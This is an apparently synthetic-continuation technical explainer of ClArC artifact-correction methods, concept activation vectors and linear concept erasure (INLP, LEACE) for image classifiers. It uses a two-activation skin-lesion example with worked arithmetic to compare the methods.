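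Suppose the network has a third activation that measures how regular the lesion's border is. The head gives it a weight of 0, because the plasters and the lesion activation were enough to fit the training data. A benign but unusual mole has a lesion activation of 0 and a plaster beside it, so it originally scores 3. After P-ClArC it scores 0, which favors neither class. The border could determine the correct class, but its weight will stay 0 unless the network is trained further.

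P-ClArC helps on images where the artifact misleads the network, such as the missed cancer in the example. It does not make the network better at judging the lesion itself, and under the method's assumptions, the scores of images without a plaster stay the same. Accuracy may even fall on an ordinary test set, where a plaster nearly always goes with the right answer. Anders and colleagues see P-ClArC's strength in giving a fairer estimate of how well a network generalises, because the artifact no longer inflates the result.

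A-ClArC and RR-ClArC do train the head, so they could raise the weight on the border. But both freeze every layer up to and including the chosen one, so the head can only learn to use features already present in the activations. If the chosen layer is the last convolutional one, VGG16 has three layers left to train and ResNet-18 has essentially one.

Without this freeze, a plaster might raise the lesion activation by 1.5 instead of raising the plaster activation by 1. The score would still rise by 3, but the change would no longer lie along $v$, so a correction aimed at $v$ would not remove it. Dreyer and colleagues note that one could, in principle, fine-tune the whole network afterwards on clean data.

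### A-ClArC: adding the artifact during fine-tuning

A-ClArC uses the same formula as P-ClArC, except that $z$ is the average over images that contain the artifact, so it inserts plasters instead of removing them. With $z$ at a plaster activation of 1, the malignant lesion without a plaster moves from (−1, 0) to (−1, 1), and its score rises from −2 to 1. Alone, this change is harmful, because the network now misclassifies an image it had classified correctly. The benefit comes from training the network on the altered activations while keeping the label "malignant".

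A common loss for a malignant image with score $s$ is $\log(1 + e^s)$, whose slope at $s = 1$ is about 0.73. With a step size of 1, a single training step subtracts 0.73 times each activation from the matching weight. The lesion activation is −1, so its weight rises from 2 to 2.73. The plaster activation is 1, so its weight falls from 3 to 2.27. The altered image now scores −0.46 and is correctly classified as malignant. The step weakened the shortcut and also strengthened the valid feature, which P-ClArC cannot do.

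Anders and colleagues chose to add the artifact because adding is usually easier than removing. An opaque watermark, for example, is simple to stamp onto a clean image, but it destroys the pixels beneath it, so the original can't be recovered. A-ClArC can also add artifacts like this directly to the photographs by blending in the watermark's pixels. For artifacts without a fixed appearance, it adds the direction to the activations. This assumes that moving an image's activations along $v$ has much the same effect as a real plaster in the photograph.

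The algorithm makes this change with a fixed probability, called the poison rate. When Anders and colleagues applied it to the hidden layers of an ImageNet model, they used a rate of 50 per cent and mixed in the artifact at half strength.

It matters that the plaster is added to randomly chosen training images rather than to all of them. If every image received one, which is how Dreyer and colleagues describe the method, the plaster activation would always be 1, and its weight of 3 would add the same amount to every score. Training could cancel this by lowering the constant term by 3 without changing the weight, and images without a plaster would then score 3 points too low. If only some of the images receive a plaster, no constant can compensate for all of them, so the weight has to change.

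Random insertion weakens the correlation but does not remove it. In the data of Nauta and colleagues, about 46 per cent of benign images and no malignant ones had a patch. Adding one to a random half of all images would raise these shares to about 73 and 50 per cent. A patch would still be weak evidence that a lesion is benign, so the network could still use it to improve its predictions. Anders and colleagues also describe a balanced version, which adds artifacts until each class has the same number of images with one.

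More broadly, Dreyer and colleagues argue that A-ClArC regularises the network only indirectly, by changing the activations it trains on, so the network may only partly unlearn the artifact.

A-ClArC adds only one small calculation to each training step, so a step takes about as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. But unlike P-ClArC, it requires the training data and a new round of training for each correction. Anders and colleagues call this "tedious and time-consuming", particularly for a developer who finds and removes artifacts one after another.

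### RR-ClArC: penalising sensitivity to the artifact

RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and changes the loss. The new term measures how strongly the output responds to a small movement along $v$:

$$L_{RR} = \left(\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a) \cdot v\right)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a)$ lists how fast the score changes with each activation. In the example, it is (2, 3) and its dot product with $v$ is 3, so the penalty starts at 3² = 9. Squaring makes the penalty the same whether the artifact raises or lowers the score.

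Fine-tuning minimises the usual classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Here the penalty is the square of the plaster weight, so it pulls that weight towards zero. If $\lambda$ times the step size is 0.1, the penalty alone shrinks the weight by a fifth at each step, from 3 to 2.4 to 1.92. After ten steps the weight is about 0.32 and the penalty about 0.1.

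The classification loss works against the penalty because RR-ClArC does not add plasters to malignant cases, so a plaster in the training data is still perfect evidence that a lesion is benign. The result depends on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. Dreyer and colleagues tried values from 50 to a trillion and chose the best one for each network and dataset on validation images. A stronger penalty improved accuracy on images with the artifact up to a point, after which accuracy fell. They expect a strong penalty to do harm if $v$ is slightly wrong or overlaps with useful features.

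RR-ClArC doesn't use a reference point $z$, so it doesn't require deciding what an artifact-free image looks like. Swapping the labels "present" and "absent" for an artifact such as brightness would reverse $v$ but leave the squared penalty unchanged.

The penalty measures only the response to a small movement along $v$, but a real plaster may cause a large one. If the head gave no weight to plaster activations below 0.5 and a weight of 3 to anything above that, the gradient along $v$ would be zero for an image with no plaster. The penalty would then also be zero, even though adding a full plaster would raise the score by 1.5. Images that do contain a plaster could still reveal the problem during training, because the gradient there is 3. A-ClArC instead trains the network on the larger movement itself.

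Computing the gradient requires an extra backward pass from the output to the chosen layer. Dreyer and colleagues found that this increased VGG16's training time by about 20 per cent on average, from 2 per cent on hand X-rays to 67 per cent on celebrity portraits. Right for the Right Reasons, which must compute the gradient all the way back to the pixels, took 73 per cent longer than ordinary fine-tuning. On the more compact EfficientNet-B0, it took up to 13 times as long.

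Most classifiers have one score per class. RR-ClArC then uses a list of numbers $m$, one for each class, to combine the scores before taking the gradient:

$$L_{RR} = \left(\nabla_a \left[m \cdot \tilde{f}(a)\right] \cdot v\right)^2$$

Setting every number in $m$ to 1 includes all classes in the penalty, but their sensitivities to the artifact can cancel. Suppose the network in the example also has a score for "malignant", equal to −2·lesion − 3·plaster. The two scores add up to zero for every image, so the penalty is zero even though both depend on the plaster. Dreyer and colleagues avoid this by choosing 1 or −1 at random for each class and each image. In the example, equal signs give a penalty of 0 and opposite signs give 6² = 36. The average is 18, the sum of the two squared sensitivities, 3² and (−3)². With any number of classes, the average penalty is still the sum of the squared sensitivities,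 so on average they don't cancel.

### When another class needs the same feature

An artifact for one class can be a valid feature for another. *Reactive Model Correction* gives the example of a network that uses hurdles to recognise horses. Hurdles often have stripes, so projecting out the hurdle direction may also weaken the network's representation of stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses.

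The same can happen with skin lesions. Suppose the network has a third class for vascular lesions, which consist of blood vessels and are often bright red. Their colour raises the plaster activation to 2, and the network computes the vascular score as 8·plaster − 9. A typical vascular lesion has activations (0, 2). It scores 6 for benign, −6 for malignant and 7 for vascular, so the network classifies it correctly.

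P-ClArC moves this lesion to (0, 0), so the first two scores become 0 and the vascular score becomes −9. The vascular score is now −9 for every image, while either the benign or the malignant score is always at least 0, so the network can no longer recognise any vascular lesion. This happens because all classes share one set of activations, and P-ClArC cannot change them for only one class. A-ClArC has the same limitation because it also alters the shared activations.

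In RR-ClArC, each class score has its own gradient, and $m$ determines which gradients are penalised. Setting $m$ to random signs for benign and malignant and to 0 for vascular would penalise only the first two. If fine-tuning then reduces the plaster weights for benign and malignant to zero and changes nothing else, the vascular lesion scores 0 for benign, 0 for malignant and 7 for vascular, so it is still classified correctly. The malignant lesion with a plaster scores −2, 2 and −1, so it is also classified correctly.

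To correct a single class, Dreyer and colleagues set its entry in $m$ to 1 and all others to 0. They used this to stop an ImageNet model from treating a timestamp as a sign of a tench (a fish), while still letting it use similar features to recognize digital clocks. Accuracy on such related classes stayed about the same.

This requires knowing for which classes the network uses the artifact improperly, and it helps only when the conflict is between classes. If the plaster direction also contained information useful for recognising benign moles, penalising the benign score would reduce the network's use of that information too.

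### R-ClArC: correcting only some images

R-ClArC keeps the projection from P-ClArC but applies it only to images that meet a condition. For each image $x$, a function $r(x)$ returns the set of artifacts to remove:

$$h_r(a) = \begin{cases} h(a, r(x)) & \text{if } r(x) \text{ contains at least one artifact} \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h(a, r(x))$ is the P-ClArC projection for the artifacts in that set. For an image with a plaster but no ruler, the projection can therefore remove the plaster direction and keep the ruler direction.

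*Reactive Model Correction* defines two conditions precisely. The class condition uses a list $\mathcal{R}_c$ of classes for each artifact $c$, and it selects the artifact when the network's original prediction is on that list:

$$r(x) = \{c : \arg\max_d f^{(d)}(x) \in \mathcal{R}_c\}$$

In this formula, $f^{(d)}(x)$ is the score for class $d$. On ISIC 2019, the lists linked plasters to ordinary moles, bright reflections to benign keratoses, and skin markers to both.

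The artifact condition uses a separate detector $t_c$ for each artifact, which outputs 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if it is not:

$$r(x) = \{c : t_c(x) = 1\}$$

In the experiments, each detector was a linear classifier that read the activations of the last convolutional layer. The researchers trained it on all available images with the artifact and up to five times as many without it. On held-out images, the detectors for the three ISIC artifacts were 91.8 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the network. Training the detectors requires artifact labels, as does computing $v$.

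The two conditions can give different results in the example. Suppose the list for plasters contains only "benign". The network classifies the malignant lesion with a plaster as benign, which triggers the projection, and the corrected scores give "malignant". It classifies the vascular lesion as vascular, which is not on the list, so the activations stay at (0, 2) and the classification stays correct. A crude detector that reports a plaster whenever the plaster activation exceeds 0.5 would also detect the plaster on the malignant lesion. But it would mistake the red of the vascular lesion for a plaster, and the projection would then remove the evidence for the correct class.

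Requiring both conditions avoids this error. It also avoids correcting images of benign moles without a plaster, which meet only the class condition. The drawback is that an image that needs correction won't get it if either condition fails.

A small simulation in the same paper shows the difference using three-dimensional points instead of images. Two artifacts occur in the first class. Points with the second artifact differ from clean points of their class partly along a coordinate that also separates the two classes, so the artifact directions overlap with valid information. P-ClArC moved many points of the second class across the decision boundary. The class condition did not change points that the model had assigned to the second class, and the artifact condition changed only points that the detectors flagged. Both conditions preserved the model's accuracy.

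The paper also suggests, but does not test, more specific conditions for applying the correction. One could correct an image only if a method such as LRP shows that the artifact contributed to the prediction, or only if the image belongs to a cluster that people have already identified as a shortcut. A doctor could also trigger the correction after looking at a relevance map.

R-ClArC doesn't train any part of the network. With the class condition, it first runs the whole network to get a prediction. If the predicted class is on a list, it projects the activations and runs the head again. This takes more computation than P-ClArC but avoids fine-tuning, which *Reactive Model Correction* describes as often infeasible for large models because of the computation and training data it requires.

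The condition limits how many images the projection can harm, but images that meet it can still lose valid features that overlap with $v$. The method also fails to correct images that should meet the condition but don't. For example, if the plaster detector misses the plaster beside the malignant lesion, the activations stay at (−1, 1), the score stays at 1, and the network still calls the lesion benign.

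## Does the estimated direction match the artifact?

In the examples so far, we assumed that the direction $v$ matches how the artifact changes the activations. In practice, researchers have to estimate $v$ from labelled images, and the two common methods can give very different directions.

### Two ways to compute a CAV

The original ClArC method takes the CAV from a linear classifier. Anders and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets of images. Ridge, lasso and logistic regression also fit linear classifiers, but with different loss functions. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights are the CAV.

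The pattern-CAV turns the prediction around. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, predict each activation from the artifact label, using a separate linear regression for every neuron. The slopes of these regressions form the CAV:

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\text{cov}[a, t]}{\sigma_t^2} = \bar{a}^+ - \bar{a}^-$$

Here $t$ is the artifact label, 1 or 0, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The vectors $\bar{a}^+$ and $\bar{a}^-$ are the average activations of images with and without the artifact. Because the label is binary, the pattern-CAV is the difference between these two averages. It has no settings to tune, whereas a classifier CAV depends on how strongly its training penalises large weights.

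### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

In the network with a lesion activation and a plaster activation, suppose a plaster adds 1 to the plaster activation and doesn't change the lesion activation, while the lighting raises both by the same random amount $e$. An image without a plaster then has activations $(e, e)$, and an image with one has $(e, 1 + e)$. The average activations of the two groups differ by $(0, 1)$, which is the correct direction.

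A classifier can do better by subtracting the lesion activation from the plaster activation. The result is 0 without a plaster and 1 with one, whatever the lighting. The classifier's weights are therefore proportional to (−1, 1), which is 45 degrees away from the true direction. The negative weight cancels the effect of the lighting and does not mean that plasters lower the lesion activation.

Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for classifiers that read brain activity. Pahde and colleagues prove a version of it for two neurons. The artifact raises only the first activation, each neuron has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and further noise with variance 1 moves both neurons along the direction $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$. Among the weight vectors $(1, w_2)$, the one whose output is least noisy has

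$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

Logistic regression gives this vector instead of the true direction (1, 0), and so does an SVM with enough samples. With $\tau$ at 45 degrees and $\sigma^2$ at 0.1, $w_2$ is −0.83 and the CAV is about 40 degrees from the true direction. The error comes from noise that is correlated between neurons. If $\tau$ is 0 or 90 degrees, the extra noise affects only one neuron, so $w_2$ is zero and the classifier gives the true direction.

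Differences in scale cause a similar error. Suppose an artifact raises two equally noisy activations by 1 each, so that a classifier gives them equal weight. If the first activation were ten times larger throughout, the artifact's direction would be (10, 1). But logistic regression without a penalty on its weights would shrink the first weight to a tenth, giving (0.1, 1), which is almost at right angles to the artifact's direction. The pattern-CAV's first component would grow tenfold with the activation, so its direction would stay correct. Rescaling the activations before training the classifier helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that people commonly skip this step.

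### Measuring the alignment

When researchers can add the artifact to an image themselves, they can observe its true direction. Dreyer and colleagues ran each image through the network with and without the artifact and recorded the change in activations, $\Delta a$. They then averaged these changes and compared the result with the CAV $h$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{h}{\|h\|} \cdot \frac{\overline{\Delta a}}{\|\overline{\Delta a}\|}$$

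This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

The test used VGG16 and three artifacts: a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, increased brightness in hand X-rays, and a nearly invisible message hidden in the pixel values of skin images. The pattern-CAVs had an overall alignment of more than 90 per cent. The CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression stayed below 60 per cent, an angle of more than 53 degrees. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 gave similar results.

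Every type of CAV aligned less closely with the change in each individual image, though alignment was often twice as high for pattern-CAVs as for the others. Some images barely change when the artifact is added. For instance, a black timestamp on a dark background has almost no effect on the activations.

Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, using skin images with a timestamp, brighter X-rays and computer-generated birds. The pattern-CAV was better aligned at every layer. Rescaling the activations improved the classifier CAVs, but they remained less well aligned than the pattern-CAV. The SVM was better at telling images with the concept from images without it. They therefore still recommend classifiers for deciding whether a concept is present, which is what the plaster detector in R-ClArC has to do.

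The alignment test somewhat favours the pattern-CAV. When researchers add an artifact to randomly chosen images, the difference between the averages for images with and without it estimates the average change it causes, which the test also uses as the true direction. Natural artifacts do not occur at random, so images with and without them differ in other ways too, and an alignment figure above 90 per cent is probably close to the best case.

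### What a wrong direction costs

The original head of the example network computes 2·lesion + 3·plaster. Suppose the estimated direction is $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), an alignment of 0.8, and the reference point is at the origin. The P-ClArC projection subtracts from the weights their component along $v$. The dot product of (2, 3) and $v$ is 3.6, so the new weights are

$$(2, 3) - 3.6 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.16, 0.12)$$

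The table shows the resulting scores, where a positive score means benign. It also includes the direction (−0.6, 0.8) for comparison. This direction has the same alignment, but its error is on the opposite side, and it gives weights of (2.72, 2.04).

| Image | Original score | $v$ = (0, 1) | $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) | $v$ = (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no plaster (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | −0.16 | 2.72 |
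| Benign, plaster (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | −0.04 | 4.76 |
| Malignant, no plaster (−1, 0) | −2 | −2 | 0.16 | −2.72 |
| Malignant, plaster (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0.28 | −0.68 |

The original network misclassifies one of the four images. After the correction with (0.6, 0.8), it misclassifies all four, including the malignant lesion without a plaster, which it now classifies as benign. This direction is almost parallel to the head's weights, so the projection removes nearly everything the head uses. The little lesion signal that remains has the wrong sign, and some plaster signal remains too.

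With the direction (−0.6, 0.8), all four classifications are correct, but the plaster still has a weight of 2.04. Removing a direction that tilts towards a valid feature destroys that feature, while removing one that tilts away from it leaves much of the shortcut in place. In the lighting example, the classifier's direction tilts away from the lesion feature. Scaled to unit length, it is (−0.71, 0.71), and removing it would lower the plaster weight only from 3 to 2.5.

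A smaller error does much less damage. If the alignment is 0.9 and the error is towards the lesion feature, the weights become (0.44, −0.21) and still classify all four images correctly, although the lesion weight is less than a quarter of its original value. RR-ClArC is also less restrictive than a fixed projection, because its penalty is zero for any weights at right angles to $v$. With $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), for example, the weights (2, −1.5) have zero penalty and classify all four images correctly.

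A mismatch between the estimated direction and the artifact also hurts performance in real networks. Pahde and colleagues corrected three networks with RR-ClArC, using different CAVs, and then added the artifact to every test image. The table gives the accuracy on these images.

| Network | Artifact | Uncorrected | SVM CAV | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness, X-rays | 50% | 70% | 75% |
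| VGG16 | Timestamp, skin images | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 | Brightness, X-rays | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| ResNet-18 | Timestamp, skin images | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness, X-rays | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp, skin images | 55% | 54% | 61% |

The pattern-CAV did better in five of the six cases. The exception was ResNet-18 on X-rays, where Pahde and colleagues suspect that other relevant signals were correlated with the artifact direction. The pattern-CAV also did better with ResNet-18 on skin images, but accuracy on images without the timestamp fell from 84 to 76 per cent.

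A wrong direction can also mislead a test of whether a model uses a concept. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) measures the share of images containing the concept for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. A share near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent influence. Pahde and colleagues ran this test on the artificial birds, where a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defines each class and everything else is random, so a network has to use that part to recognise the class. TCAV detected this reliance as clearly as the score allows in all three networks when it used pattern-CAVs, but understated it in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 when it used classifier CAVs.

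### Choosing the layer

The artifact's direction may be easier to capture in some layers than in others. Anders and colleagues computed SVM CAVs at several depths of VGG16 for artifacts they had found in ImageNet. To see what a CAV represented, they cut the network off at the CAV's layer, used the CAV as the output and traced that output back to the pixels with LRP.

For the laptop lids, the map showed the lid's whole outline at layer 4 but only its corners at layer 10. For the mannequin heads in the "stole" class, the later layer matched the artifact better. The CAV responded to both the head and the stole at layer 4, but almost only to the head at layer 10. The lids occupy much the same pixels in every image, so an early layer can represent them well. Mannequin heads vary in position and pose, so a single direction can represent them only in a later layer, where the features are less sensitive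 to those differences.

The same was true of A-ClArC, which worked best at the input for a jigsaw pattern printed over photographs and at layer 10 for the mannequin heads. However, Anders and colleagues measured this by adding the CAV itself to the activations of the test images. They point out that unless the CAV represents the artifact correctly, the result does not show that the network ignores the artifact. In the class "ocarina", a small wind instrument, fine-tuning failed to reduce the relevance of the whole coloured pattern that served as the artifact. They suspect that the pattern varied too much between images or that the example images did not define it precisely enough.

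A convincing relevance map does not establish that a CAV's direction is right either, though a map can reveal a CAV that responds to the wrong part of an image. In tests by Dreyer and colleagues, maps for SVM and ridge CAVs highlighted the three planted artifacts about as well as maps for pattern-CAVs did, even though the SVM and ridge CAVs had alignment below 60 per cent.

A simple artifact does not always require an early layer either. Pahde and colleagues corrected the brightness shortcut in VGG16 after the eleventh of its 13 convolutional layers. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, but they say that it may not always be the best choice and that how to find the best layer is still an open question.

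### When the artifact comes with something else

The pattern-CAV is robust to noise unrelated to the artifact label, but not to features that tend to occur with the artifact. Suppose plasters appear only beside benign lesions, so every image with a plaster has activations (1, 1). Of the images without a plaster, half are benign, at (1, 0), and half are malignant, at (−1, 0), so their average is (0, 0). The pattern-CAV is then (1, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1, which combines the plaster with the benign appearance of the lesion. Projecting it out changes the head's weights to (−0.5, 0.5). The network then misclassifies three of the four images and gives the fourth, a benign lesion with a plaster, a score of 0, which favours neither class.

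Comparing only benign images with and without a plaster gives the correct direction, (0, 1). Anders and colleagues compute the artifact direction this way, within a single class. But a direction estimated from one class may fit other classes less well, which they give as a possible reason why P-ClArC's results varied so much on coloured digits.

Using images from only one class does not help if the artifact always appears with the same valid feature. In one group of "stole" photographs, every image had rounded corners and showed the same person wearing the same blue stole. Anders and colleagues computed a CAV from these images at each of two layers and applied P-ClArC. At layer 4, the correction reduced the relevance of the corners. At layer 10, it mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole, which is a valid feature for the class, and the relevance of the corners increased.

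No formula could have separated the corners from the stole using those photographs alone, because the artifact label marked both equally well. For an artifact this simple, one could add rounded corners to other pictures and measure the change in activations directly. That is much harder for a natural artifact such as a shirt collar. In another test, the collar's CAV also responded to uncovered ears.

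High classification accuracy does not rule out this kind of confusion. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained classifier CAVs for 148 kinds of object, including horses, on the activations of ResNet50. For each object, they collected 50 images that the classifier had wrongly labelled as containing it. They then trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from other images without the object. The second horse classifier was therefore trained without any images of horses.

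On new images, the original classifiers detected the right object with an average accuracy of 81 per cent, and the classifiers trained without it reached 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The average cosine between the two CAVs for the same object was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room. Some of this similarity comes from the procedure, because the mistaken images by definition lie far along the first CAV. The procedure does not explain the 74 per cent accuracy as easily. Much of what a CAV detects can be an object's usual surroundings, so a plaster CAV that identifies plasters accurately may still point partly towards something else.

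### Separating correlated concepts

If the other concept also has labels, researchers can try to separate the two directions. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied CelebA, which labels 40 attributes of each face. Beards and neckties often occur together in its photographs of men, and the pattern-CAVs for the two attributes point in similar directions. When the researchers added the necktie direction to a face in an image generator, the new face had a necktie, a moustache and glasses.

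Their method adjusts all the CAVs together to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2$$

The rows of $C$ are the CAVs, so $CC^\top$ contains the cosine between every pair, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The second term is zero when all CAVs have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The first term is the usual pattern-CAV loss, which keeps each direction close to its data, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. A very large $\alpha$ would produce perpendicular directions with little connection to the concepts.

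In VGG16 and ResNet-18, the CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. In VGG16, the CAV for "pale skin" improved the most and the CAV for "young" worsened the most.

Erogullari and colleagues then tested the effect on P-ClArC. They added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the images of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that VGG16 would learn it as a sign of blond hair. They added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10 per cent of those without. With the ordinary pattern-CAV, the correction slightly improved accuracy on images with the timestamp but clearly reduced it on clean images. With the adjusted CAV, accuracy was good on both. Relevance maps showed that the ordinary pattern-CAV responded to the timestamp and the box, and the adjusted one mainly to the timestamp.

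The plaster example shows why this can work and where it might fail. The entangled plaster direction (0.71, 0.71) is 45 degrees from the lesion direction (1, 0). If both turn by the same amount until they are perpendicular, the plaster direction becomes (0.38, 0.92). This is still not exact, but projecting it out now leaves all four images correctly classified. The penalty would be just as low if only the lesion direction moved, but the correction would then be as harmful as before. Only the data term can give one solution a lower loss than the other. Two concepts may also have true directions in the network that are not perpendicular, and making their CAVs perpendicular would then move at least one CAV away from its true direction.

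The method also needs labels for whatever accompanies the artifact. CelebA provides them for 40 attributes, but a hospital that has labelled only plasters in its images has no labels for the shade of the surrounding skin or the type of camera. Erogullari and colleagues suggest that future work could use partly supervised training to find such unlabelled concepts.

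## What projection guarantees, compared with concept erasure

P-ClArC removes whatever the activations contain along one direction, but traces of the artifact may remain along others. Researchers have studied this problem mainly as concept erasure, often by trying to remove gender from representations of text.

Concept erasure changes representations so that no classifier of a given kind can predict the concept from them. ClArC only has to stop one classifier from using the concept, which Anders and colleagues call desensitising a trained model. RR-ClArC can do this without erasing the concept. In the network with a lesion and a plaster activation, it lowers the head's plaster weight from 3 towards 0 and leaves the activations unchanged. The diagnosis then no longer depends on the plaster activation, even though that activation is still 1 for an image with a plaster and a new classifier could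 use it to detect plasters perfectly.

Erasure is necessary when other people will train their own classifiers on the same activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that shares activations from chest X-rays instead of the images. The recipients should be able to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but not whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. The hospital cannot control what they train, so it needs a guarantee that the activations themselves do not reveal the tube. A clinic that wants its own skin classifier to ignore plasters needs only a weaker guarantee, but erasure would help there too, because a classifier cannot use information that has been removed.

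### Removing one direction or many

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the first widely used erasure method of this kind. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and projects out the classifier's weight vector, as P-ClArC does with a classifier CAV. It then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

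The lighting example, where the activations are $(e, e)$ without a plaster and $(e, 1 + e)$ with one, shows why one round is not enough. Projecting out the best classifier's direction, (−1, 1), replaces both activations with their average, which is $e$ without a plaster and $0.5 + e$ with one. A second classifier, with direction (1, 1), can still use the difference of 0.5. Projecting out that direction too sets both activations to zero.

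Real representations have more dimensions, but INLP removes many of them. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The accuracy of a linear classifier that distinguished male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

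Mean projection needs only one round for two classes. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) project along the difference between the average representations of the two groups. In the lighting example, that direction is (0, 1), and the projection moves every image to $(e, 0)$ whether it has a plaster or not. On word embeddings, one projection for two classes, or two for three, hid gender from linear classifiers as effectively as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

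INLP scored better than mean projection on some tests of word similarity and bias, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by adding random projections after mean projection. The gains therefore came from deleting dimensions, not from removing more of the concept.

### The condition for linear guardedness

Erasure researchers call a representation linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict the concept from it better than a constant guess. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the classifier's output, such as the usual cross-entropy loss. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the activations $a$ have zero covariance with the concept label $t$, or equivalently when the two groups have the same average activations:

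$$\text{cov}[a, t] = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \bar{a}^+ = \bar{a}^-$$

One half of the proof assumes that the two groups have the same average activations. For a convex loss, a classifier's average loss on a group is at least the loss it would have if it gave every image the group's average output. A linear classifier's average output is its output at the average activations, so it is the same for both groups. The classifier can therefore do no better than a constant guess that gives every image this output.

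For the other half, suppose the covariance is not zero. At the best constant guess, where the activations have zero weight, the gradient of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is $-\text{cov}[a, t]$. A small step in the direction of the covariance therefore lowers the loss, so a linear classifier can beat the constant guess.

### What P-ClArC guarantees

The theorem applies directly to P-ClArC. The correction $h(a) = (I - vv^\top)a + vv^\top z$ multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. Constants do not affect covariance, so

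$$\text{cov}[h(a), t] = (I - vv^\top)\,\text{cov}[a, t]$$

If $v$ is the pattern-CAV scaled to unit length, the covariance is a multiple of $v$, so the projection maps it to zero. P-ClArC with a pattern-CAV is therefore mean projection plus a constant shift, and it linearly guards the artifact label on the images used to compute $v$. The version for several artifacts does the same for each artifact's label.

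Projecting along a classifier CAV gives no such guarantee. If the alignment $s$ is the cosine between the CAV and the difference in averages, the projection leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1 - s^2}$ of that difference's length, which is 80 per cent when $s = 0.6$. Dreyer and colleagues measured alignments below 0.6 between classifier CAVs and the true directions of planted artifacts, so a single projection along one of these CAVs can leave most of the artifact's signal in place.

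Even an exact pattern-CAV guarantees zero covariance only on the images used to estimate it. He et al. applied LEACE, which enforces the same condition, to the activations of four image models on celebrity portraits. A linear classifier trained and tested on the images used to fit LEACE had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level. On images of new people, the average AUC was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model.

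Pooling can weaken the guarantee as well. A convolutional layer produces a separate activation vector for each position in the image, and a CAV may be computed from their average. Suppose an artifact raises one neuron's activation by 1 on the left of the image and lowers it by 1 on the right. The average does not change, so the CAV does not capture the effect, but later layers that process positions separately can still use it.

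If a single linear layer follows the projection, the theorem covers everything the head can compute. But VGG16's head has nonlinear functions between its layers, so it could use information that no linear classifier can detect.

### How much else the projection changes

Many projections satisfy the condition, and they differ in how much they disturb the rest of the representation. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest average squared change of any map that multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. It first rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in all directions and no correlations. Then it projects out the concept's direction and reverses the rescaling. For a single yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to

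$$r(a) = a - \frac{w^\top(a - \bar{a})}{w^\top d}\,d, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}d$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, $\bar{a}$ is the average over all images and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector $w$ is proportional to the weights of a linear classifier fitted by least squares. LEACE therefore uses both kinds of CAV. It uses a classifier direction to measure how much of the concept an image contains and the pattern direction to subtract it, while P-ClArC uses the same vector for both steps.

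The difference appears when activations are correlated. For example, suppose two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The concept shifts only $x_2$. An orthogonal projection, as in P-ClArC, maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, 0)$. The mean squared change is the variance of $x_2$, which is 1.

LEACE maps the same point to $(x_1, 0.5x_1)$. Part of $x_2$ is predictable from $x_1$, which contains nothing about the concept, so LEACE can keep that part. The mean squared change is

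$$\mathbb{E}[(x_2 - 0.5x_1)^2] = 1 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$$

If a frozen head computes $2x_1 + 3x_2$, the mean squared change in its score falls from 9 to 6.75. The two projections would be the same if the activations were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

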